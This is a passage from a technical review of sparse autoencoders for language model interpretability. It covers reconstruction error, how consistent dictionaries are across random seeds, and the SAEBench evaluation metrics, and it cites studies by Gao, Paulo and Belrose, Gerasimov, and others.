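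Gao and colleagues found that explained variance and prediction loss usually improved together when they added latents and kept L0 fixed, but the two can diverge. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation vector for the first token in a text is more than ten times as long as those for other tokens. The SAEs reconstructed this vector unusually well relative to its length, but replacing the vector with its reconstruction harmed predictions more than doing so at other positions. The preprint suggests that the model relies on these large values to process later tokens.

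### What the GPT-4 result means

Gao and colleagues report that their GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. They also express the reconstruction gap in terms of pretraining compute, which is easier to interpret. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

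These figures are compatible because language models need much more compute for a small improvement in loss. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12 percent higher. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost nine tenths of its abilities. The comparison also uses average loss, and two models with the same average loss can make quite different mistakes.

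The team didn't have enough compute to finish training the SAE with 16 million latents, and further training would probably have narrowed the gap. But they used passages of only 64 tokens, and in GPT-2 small they found later tokens harder to reconstruct, so the gap might be larger on long documents.

Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that models performed imperfectly with reconstructed activations. They suggest several explanations. Researchers may not yet be good at training SAEs, or may have to accept more active latents per token. Part of the signal may be dense, or otherwise hard for an SAE to learn. Or the basic assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to look at what the reconstructions leave out.

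### Whether SAE errors are worse than random errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors were "pathological". In GPT-2 small, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. If the SAE's errors were random, the two changes should have had similar effects, so it seemed that SAEs were systematically losing something important to the model's predictions.

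In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replicated the result but questioned the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and moving an activation in a direction with little variation may barely affect the model's output. They therefore moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations, or between two random vectors with matching mean and covariance. Most of the apparent pathology then disappeared. At layer 6, the SAE errors had nearly the same effect as the matched random vectors, although the comparison varied considerably at other layers.

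This is a good answer to the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. Lee and Heimersheim point out that if activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of real features. An error that does as much damage as such a mixture could well contain real features that the SAE has dropped or confused.

Their experiments also included end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's final predictions. These SAEs tend to have large reconstruction errors that hardly affect the predictions. But moving activations along their latent directions did not change the model's output more than moving them along the latent directions of ordinary SAEs.

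Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations out of SAE latents. Adding latents together did not reproduce the behaviour of real activations, though matching some of the latents' statistics and geometry brought the artificial activations closer. But GPT-2's output barely changes when a real activation moves a short distance, and the artificial ones lacked this stability. A list of latents leaves out something about how they combine that affects GPT-2's behaviour.

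### The part that larger dictionaries do not remove

If SAEs only lacked latents for rare features, larger SAEs should steadily close the gap. Gao and colleagues found that their results fitted a different pattern better, in which part of the error never goes away. They modelled the unexplained share of the variance as one term that falls as latents are added and another that depends only on k, the number active per token:

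constant part = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

According to the fit, even an unlimited number of latents would leave about 20% of the variance in GPT-4's activations unexplained for k = 32, and about 18% for k = 128.

The formula can't hold for arbitrarily large SAEs, because a large enough one could store a separate direction for every activation. It describes the sizes that the team could train, and they don't fully understand why the constant is there. It may be there because activations contain something like unstructured noise. For pure noise in 768 dimensions, they found that ten times as many latents would reduce the error by only about 9 percent, compared with about 45 percent for GPT-2 small's activations.

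Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined SAE error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They use "dark matter" to mean all the variance that an SAE fails to explain, including the part that larger SAEs can explain. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and ran openly available SAEs on them. Then they fitted a linear map to predict each error vector from the original activation, and tested it on held-out activations.

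The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the errors, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs largely fail to learn some regions of activation space. They checked whether the map was merely correcting for shrinkage. If it were, the predicted error would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5, so shrinkage was not the main explanation.

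The linearly predictable error shrank in wider SAEs, which suggests that it includes features the narrower ones had not learned. At the middle layers Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the remainder, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew at a fixed L0. At some other layers, it fell slightly with size. It also fell when more latents could fire, so the limit depends on how sparse the description has to be, as it does in OpenAI's formula.

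Several tests support the distinction between linear and nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on linear error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the one trained on nonlinear error, whose latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These modest differences are consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer ordinary features. Both kinds of error raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

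Nonlinear error is also hard to reduce. The team kept a trained dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each input. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part. SAEs on earlier parts of the model did slightly better, predicting 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error.

Part of the nonlinear error may come from the SAE's own nonlinear encoder, so the error doesn't necessarily show that the model stores information nonlinearly. Engels and colleagues also found that a linear function of the activation could predict the activation's squared length almost perfectly, as would be expected if activations were sums of many nearly perpendicular features. Their forecast for much larger SAEs assumes that a trend across existing sizes will continue. The evidence is stronger for a persistent weakness of current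 SAEs than for a permanent limit on the method.

### What a small gap establishes

If an SAE has a small gap on both measures, its latents preserve nearly all the information that later layers need to predict the test text. Any complete explanation built from latents requires this, because a description of the latents cannot account for anything missing from the reconstruction that the model depends on.

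But, as absorption illustrates, a small gap doesn't show that the latents match the model's features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE that covers the whole activation space with directions and uses one latent per input. It would reconstruct everything perfectly but reveal no structure. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs had high explained variance on artificial data despite missing most of the true features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training compute, reconstruction can seem to have converged while dictionaries from different random initializations are barely more alike than random ones.

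A small gap doesn't show that people can understand the latents, either. To test reconstruction and understanding together, Gao and colleagues replaced the latents' real activations with those predicted by simple explanations, decoded the result, and measured GPT-2 small's prediction loss. The explanations were short patterns of tokens, some with wildcards. They captured more of the model's behaviour than pairs of adjacent tokens did and worked better for larger and sparser SAEs. A large loss in this test is hard to interpret, though, because these patterns can't describe a latent that responds to an abstract idea.

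## Whether retraining yields the same dictionary

If an SAE recovers the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should recover them too. Bricken and colleagues' early comparison found a median correlation of 0.72, but it used dictionaries from different language models. A cleaner test keeps the model, the data and the order of the data fixed, and changes only the random seed, the number that determines the SAE's starting weights. Seed dependence is the resulting difference between the dictionaries.

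### Matching the latents of two SAEs

Shuffling an SAE's latents leaves its output unchanged, so latent 12 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 12 in another. Before comparing two dictionaries, researchers have to work out which latents correspond.

Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, and even the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given one would have a similarity of only about 0.15. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore far above chance, but the match can be loose, because at exactly 0.7 only about half of each vector's squared length lies along the other.

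The simplest rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but several latents can then have the same neighbour. Suppose latent A₁ has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to latents B₁ and B₂, while A₂ has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Both A latents are closest to B₁. A one-to-one matching can pair A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂, for a total similarity of 1.0, or A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for a total of 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the highest total without trying every possibility.

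### How many latents reappear

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each SAE in the first pair had 32,768 latents. They trained this pair on 8 billion tokens, using activations from a feedforward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in Pythia 160M, a small open model.

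They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the two SAEs' latents, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings matched it with the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. The similarities formed two clusters, so most latents were paired with either a close counterpart or a largely unrelated one.

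Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many SAEs one trained, although nine runs are too few to extrapolate from with much confidence.

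Some of the unmatched latents responded to recognizable patterns. Paulo and Belrose scored automated descriptions of the latents by how often a language model could use them to pick out the activating passages. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the model using its description was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, and latents found in more SAEs had better descriptions on average. Still, the example shows that a researcher with a single SAE can miss a pattern that another seed would have revealed.

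The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more of them to fire, and rose with longer training. They infer from this that absorption is not the main cause of the differences between dictionaries, because absorption gets worse with longer training and in sparser SAEs. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used L1 training and smaller dictionaries, found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared. To explain the difference between L1 and TopK SAEs, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest in the conference version of the paper that the SAE loss has many local optima, and that the TopK rule may make this worse because its output jumps when one latent displaces another from the top k.

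### Changing the size of the dictionary

Dictionary size also affects which latents an SAE learns, even when the model and data stay the same. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to test whether SAEs find a "canonical" set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

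"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" introduces SAE stitching to test completeness. The method adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the combined SAE is adding the same information twice, and the paper calls the latent a reconstruction latent. A reconstruction latent can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

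Testing every combination would take too long, so the team sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2 small, they set the boundary at 0.7 because latents below it tended to improve the reconstruction. They moved in steps from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones. Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average.

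The novel latents show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Training ever larger SAEs until no novel latents appear would introduce another problem, because larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with just one. Using fewer latents lowers the L1 penalty, as absorption does, but the incentive to combine features exists even when colour and shape occur independently.

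The team looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a "meta-SAE", an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It broke down a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of these parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs.

The meta-SAE has a weakness as a test of atomicity because, like an ordinary SAE, it is trained to find sparse sums. A model could store Einstein as a single unit whose direction lies near those of related concepts, and the meta-SAE might still break it down. The experiment therefore supports the claim that dictionary size sets the level of detail more strongly than the claim that the model builds Einstein from parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

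### What the unstable latents contribute

Counting shared latents treats them all as equally important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* how much the latents that don't reappear matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 fired per token. All 96 SAEs saw the same data in the same order.

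For each latent in one SAE, the team counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The share with a match estimates the latent's probability of reappearing, which averaged about 0.75. Few latents were near this average. About 52 percent were "stable", reappearing in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5 percent.

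The team then ablated latents from each group, four unstable ones for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent). Although the ablated unstable latents therefore fired about 1.6 times as often in total, removing them barely changed explained variance or GPT-2's prediction loss, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

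Unstable latents also tended to respond to the spelling of words. A typical description was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" for an unstable latent and "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions" for a stable one. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of descriptions for unstable latents and 11 percent for stable ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy from the descriptions alone.

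This makes seed dependence look less damaging than a count of latents does, at least for reconstructing ordinary text. However, explained variance and prediction loss are averages over many tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in a million can hardly affect either. A small average effect therefore gives little reassurance to a researcher who wants to use an SAE to monitor for something rare.

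Gerasimov and colleagues also examined which subspace the unstable latents lie in. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a group of directions, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs. So although the individual latents changed with the seed, they lay in largely the same subspace.

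That region was smaller than the one stable latents occupied, but still substantial. The team measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions spreads across. It was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents, or 59 to 65 percent of the 768 available dimensions, and about 620 for equally large groups of stable latents.

A toy model shows that SAEs can consistently recover a region even when the individual latents in it change between training runs. The team generated artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of 8 features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. They also consistently recovered much of the plane, but because a plane allows many choices of axes, latents for the other 20 features reappeared only about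 a quarter of the time.

This shows that crowding into a few dimensions is enough to cause seed dependence. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show crowding causes all of the seed dependence in GPT-2. With longer training, the unstable share fell early on and then levelled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion tokens.

### Why 30 percent and 75 percent are compatible

Both headline results measure what share of one SAE's latents have a match in another. A mean reappearance probability of 0.75 implies that 75 percent do, on average. The results look contradictory, but they come from different SAEs and matching rules.

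| Study | Model and location | Latents | What counts as a match | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward network | About 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, feedforward network | 32,768 | Same rule | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | 16,384 | Any decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 | About 75% |

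One-to-one matching explains little of the gap between the two studies. Both teams tried matching latents one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm and by nearest neighbour, and the choice hardly changed which latents matched. Their treatment of the encoder may explain more. Paulo and Belrose counted a match only if both the encoder and decoder directions agreed, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder. The extra requirement can only lower the number of matches.

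The Llama SAE also had eight times as many latents as the GPT-2 one, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 8 to 5 percent at layer 7 of GPT-2, while rising from 6 to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in feedforward networks than in the residual stream for GPT-2, but not for Pythia.

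Neither team varied all these factors together, so their work does not show exactly how much each contributes to the gap. The figures are not good estimates for an SAE of another size on another model, and anyone who relies on particular latents would have to retrain the SAE and check whether those latents reappear.

### Two readings of the disagreement

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete, universal list of the features the model uses. If there were one correct list and SAE training reliably found it, two runs would agree. But the runs disagree on more than half of their latents, so at least one must be wrong about many of them.

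The differences between training runs are strong evidence against treating any single SAE as the correct list of a model's features. They are much weaker evidence that no such list exists, because training could be getting stuck in different local optima and the model might have definite features that no run fully recovers.

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to a free choice of basis, where SAEs trained from different seeds end up with different axes for the same region of activation space. They cite a related argument by Bhalla and colleagues that a concept spread over several dimensions can have more than one valid description in an SAE. On this view, an unstable latent still carries information about the model, but the reliable unit is the subspace rather than the individual latent.

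In their toy model, however, the SAEs failed to recover the 20 features in the plane, which were real because the experimenters had put them there. A stable region filled with unstable latents could therefore mean that the model has no preferred directions there, or that it has some and the SAE can't find them. The experiments on GPT-2 do not distinguish between these two explanations.

Retraining can show that a latent depends on the random seed, but a latent that appears in every run may still be wrong. When absorption gives a merged dictionary a lower loss than the correct one, every run may learn the same merged latents.

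### Making dictionaries more consistent

Other researchers treat seed dependence as a fault that better training could fix. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency between runs should be a standard measure of SAE quality, and that high consistency is already possible. They pair latents with the Hungarian algorithm and average the size of the cosine similarities. For two dictionaries of m latents, with directions d and d′, the score is

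PW-MCC = (1/m) × the highest possible total of |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)| over all one-to-one pairings

They report a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. The score is the average similarity across pairs of latents, so it can differ from the share of latents that the SAEs have in common. If 60 percent of the pairs matched perfectly and the other 40 percent had a similarity of 0.5, the score would be 0.80, but only 60 percent would pass the usual threshold.

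Song and colleagues support their case with a uniqueness theorem. If two dictionaries both reproduce the data exactly with k active latents per input, and neither can produce the same vector from two different combinations of k latents, then for suitable data the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. But the guarantee requires a data set of k × C(m, k)² vectors, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. For an SAE the size of those that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, that is more than 10³⁶⁰ vectors. Smaller data sets may be enough in practice, but real SAEs also don't reconstruct their data exactly, so the theorem gives little assurance that retraining them would yield the same dictionary.

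The synthetic test had only 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. A TopK SAE recovered directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard L1 SAE. But the experimenters had given the TopK SAE the correct number of latents and the correct k, and nobody knows these values for a language model.

On real activations, too, Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 ones, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose found. Different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the conflict. Like Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK ones, but they also found them worse at reconstruction. With about 62 latents active per token, their L1 SAE had 81 percent stable latents and only 0.3 percent unstable ones, but it explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for the TopK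 SAE. A JumpReLU SAE balanced stability and reconstruction better, with 3.4 percent unstable latents and 88 percent of the variance explained.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) restrict each decoder direction of SAEs on vision models to the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of data points. In practice, the method clusters the activations and builds each direction as a weighted average of the cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from these averages. Fel, Lubana and colleagues report that anchoring directions to the data in this way makes dictionaries significantly more stable.

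Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the explanation. In the original experiments, every run started with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions, so the dictionaries could agree after training only because they were identical before it. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish this from "stabilization", in which dictionaries that start far apart become more alike.

To separate the two, they gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same shared starting point without the geometric restriction. They then measured the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between matched latents. For activations from Pythia 160M, this was 0.20 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.17 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.11 for ordinary SAEs with the shared start. For image activations, the figures were 0.43, 0.24 and 0.07. The shared start alone produced more agreement than the full archetypal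 method. On Pythia, the archetypal SAEs also reconstructed activations worse, explaining 76 percent of the variance compared with 94 percent for ordinary SAEs with random starts.

Archetypal SAEs were also tested with random starts. After 50 million tokens, the distance from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run had fallen from 0.88 to about 0.35. For ordinary SAEs it fell to about 0.17, so the restriction seemed to slow convergence.

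These experiments show that the original comparison could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of its starting point. They are less conclusive about whether the restriction ever helps, because they cover only one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of a small language model, with no search over training settings. Shared starting weights can affect other comparisons too. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, which may partly explain why one study was able to match Gemma Scope latents across layers.

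*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a competing remedy, which requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal one. If an input is just the decoder direction d scaled by a strength s, the encoder row e computes s(e·d) (ignoring the offsets), which is the correct strength when e·d = 1. Ordinary training doesn't constrain this product, and it was near zero for many latents in existing SAEs. The constraint removes some of the freedom that lets different seeds reach different solutions.

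In a test on Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, aligned SAEs were more similar across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training, which covered only 50 million tokens. Seed dependence falls early in training anyway, so the result may partly reflect aligned SAEs converging faster. The test doesn't show how large their advantage would be after billions of tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined several SAEs instead of changing how each one trains. They pooled the latents from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probabilities to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE and far fewer unstable latents. The stability is partly due to selecting reproducible latents, so the small loss in reconstruction is the more informative result. Some latents became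 less reproducible during the further training, which suggests that directions specific to one seed can still help an SAE reconstruct its data.

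## What SAEBench measures and what it found

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately, and learn much the same dictionary in every run, without having a good latent for any concept a researcher wants to find. To check whether it has one, researchers need tasks where they know the concept in advance. Several teams built such tests in 2024, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) assembled eight metrics into what is now the standard suite.

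### Earlier tests

Researchers proposed at least five new SAE designs in 2024 and usually compared them by plotting reconstruction quality against L0. The other common test, automated interpretability, rarely showed a difference between the designs. Anthropic's interpretability team found in August 2024 that most of the new designs performed about equally well, and better than the standard ReLU SAE.

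Board games have concepts that are either true or false of any position. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained over 500 SAEs on a small model that predicts chess moves and over 500 on one that predicts Othello moves. The models' only input is lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that linear probes can recover the board state from their activations. The team could therefore check latents against statements such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such statements, one for each of 12 types of piece on each of 64 squares.

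The team computed two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they found the latent whose firing best predicted each statement, and averaged the F1 scores of these latents. For board reconstruction, they kept only latents whose firing correctly predicted some statement at least 95 percent of the time, and measured how accurately the board in new games could be reconstructed from these latents together. The best chess scores were 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction, compared with 0.98 on both for linear probes. The best Othello scores were 0.52 and 0.95, compared with 0.99 on both for linear probes.

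The two scores differed because the latents together held most of the information about the board, but few of them corresponded to a single statement. For example, a latent that fires only on a common arrangement of pieces correctly indicates where each of those pieces is, but it doesn't fire in other positions that have one of them on the same square. SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on the new scores than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the older measures, loss recovered and L0. But the researchers chose the statements, so a latent that tracked some other property of the game earned no credit.

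Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with a dictionary that they built from labels. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and their order. For each value of an attribute, the team computed a direction:

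direction for a value = average activation over sentences with that value − average activation over all sentences

Adding three of these directions to the overall average approximates any activation in the task. To change "Mary" to another name, the team subtracted one direction and added another. More than 80 percent of the time, such edits produced the same next word as swapping in the activation from a real sentence with the new name.

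SAEs did worse. Editing the latents of SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, but it took more edits. With SAEs trained on ordinary web text, it often took 32 or more edits to have a measurable effect. These SAEs gave about as much control as SAEs trained on the task with decoder directions fixed at random values. The team had not tuned its SAEs thoroughly, so better ones might have narrowed the difference. A larger problem is that the test is hard to use widely, because it requires a detailed account of how the model performs the task, and researchers have such accounts for very few tasks.

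### How the team built SAEBench

SAEBench runs on ordinary language models and doesn't require knowing how they work. The team released a beta version in December 2024 and a revised version in March 2025, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML that year. For the revised version, they trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and P-anneal. P-anneal penalises the sum of zᵖ over the latents' activations z and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents.

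The team trained each design in three sizes, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and at six target L0 values from 20 to 640. They trained the SAEs on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia 160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. This removes differences in training data and duration that make published SAEs hard to compare. The team also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents.

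Researchers outside the large companies can afford to run the tests. After some initial setup, computing all eight metrics for an SAE with 16,000 latents takes about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs of that size on 200 million tokens costs about a dollar, in a comment on the forum post announcing the beta, *SAEBench* (Can, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024).

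The metrics bear on different claims about SAEs: that latents match the model's features, that people can understand them, and that they are useful.

| Metric | Data | Claim it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Web text | Matching, as a minimum requirement |
| Automated interpretability | General text, with GPT-4o-mini as judge | Understanding |
| Sparse probing | 35 labelled tasks from five datasets | Matching |
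| Absorption | English words and word parts in the model's vocabulary | Matching |
| RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | Matching and usefulness |
| Unlearning | Biology questions, with other subjects as a check | Usefulness |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Biographies and product reviews | Matching and usefulness |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Biographies and product reviews | Matching |

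These tests give indirect evidence about whether latents match the model's features. Most of them compare latents with concepts that people have named, such as "nurse" or "written in French", and the model may not store each of those concepts as one feature.

### Loss recovered and automated interpretability

SAEBench calculates loss recovered in the usual way. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good balance between reconstruction and sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.

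For automated interpretability, SAEBench samples 1,000 latents that are not dead. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each latent from passages that activate it. The model then receives 14 new passages in random order and uses the description to predict which activate the latent. Two are among the latent's strongest activating passages, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

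A judge that always answered "no" would therefore score about 71 percent, because it would be right about the ten random passages unless one happened to activate the latent, so high scores are less impressive than they look. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a score of 0.84 for a widely used Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. Even so, Gemma Scope latents scored well above neurons, individual entries of the residual stream, and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

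### Sparse probing, step by step

Sparse probing tests whether an SAE has a few latents that together detect a given concept. One task is to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. SAEBench uses 4,000 reviews for training and 1,000 for testing, cuts each to 128 tokens, and runs them through the language model. The SAE's encoder converts each token's activations into latent strengths, which are then averaged over the review to give one number per latent.

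The next step is to choose k latents. For each latent, the team subtracts its average over negative training reviews from its average over positive ones. To take invented numbers, suppose that one latent averages 0.9 on positive reviews and 0.2 on negative ones, and another averages 2.0 and 1.8. With k = 1, the team picks the first, because its difference of 0.7 is larger. They then fit a logistic regression to that latent's strength z:

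probability that the review is positive = 1 / (1 + e^−(wz + c))

If the fit gives w = 6 and c = −3.3, the classifier calls a review positive when z is above 0.55. A review with z = 0.8 gets a 0.82 probability of being positive. The score for this task is the share of test reviews that the classifier labels correctly. The team repeats the procedure for the other tasks, which include recognising professions, languages, programming languages and news topics, and averages the scores.

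The SAE is trained without the labels, so high accuracy with one latent suggests that the SAE has learned something close to the concept. The method for choosing latents is crude because it ignores how much each latent varies within a class. It can therefore choose a latent that fires strongly on everything over a weaker one that separates the classes better. But earlier research had found that this simple rule did about as well as more complex ones.

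The same procedure applied to single entries of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream gave an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better. The Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested scored 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five. But the SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, and Gao and colleagues had called a similar measure "quite noisy" even with 61 tasks. With k = 1, the result depends on at most 35 latents, or about 0.05 percent of the latents in an SAE with 65,000.

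### Absorption, RAVEL and unlearning

SAEBench's absorption metric uses the first-letter spelling task and also counts partial absorption. Suppose the main latents for "begins with S" contribute 2 units along the probe's direction on the word "short", and other latents contribute 3. The absorption score for that word is 3/(2 + 3) = 0.6. SAEBench averages this score over the words that the probe classifies correctly. By default, any other latent that points even slightly along the probe's direction can count as absorbing, so some of the score may come from chance overlaps.

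RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues developed for interpretability methods in general, tests whether researchers can change one fact without changing related ones. For example, they might try to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. They run the SAE on "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy some of Tokyo's latent strengths into Paris, decode the result and let the model continue. The cause score is how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score is how often the other facts stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two.

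A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects which latents to copy. RAVEL therefore measures how well the facts can be separated using labels, not how easily a person could find the right latents. When the team also used labels to learn the directions, instead of taking them from an SAE, the score was 0.87. The Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.71 in Chanin's tests.

The unlearning metric comes from work by Farrell and colleagues on removing hazardous knowledge. The team finds latents that fire often on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, sets them to a negative value whenever they fire, and tests the model on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They try 16 combinations of settings and report the one that lowers accuracy on biology most while keeping accuracy on subjects such as history and geography above 99 percent.

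Unlearning is the most practical test of the eight, but Gemma-2-2B could answer enough questions in only one of the available unlearning datasets. Scores also depend heavily on the layer. In the deepest layers the team tested in the two Gemma models, Gemma Scope SAEs of every size scored close to zero.

### Removing a concept from a classifier

The last two metrics test whether a small group of latents contains all of a concept and little else. Changing a fact, as in RAVEL, may take only a few influential latents, even if many others also carry the concept. But setting latents to zero removes the concept completely only if the researcher has found every latent that carries it.

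Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, developed both metrics from a method called SHIFT. In SHIFT, a person inspects the latents that influence a biased classifier and removes the irrelevant ones. For SCR, the team automates this. They train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then use a gender probe to rank the latents by

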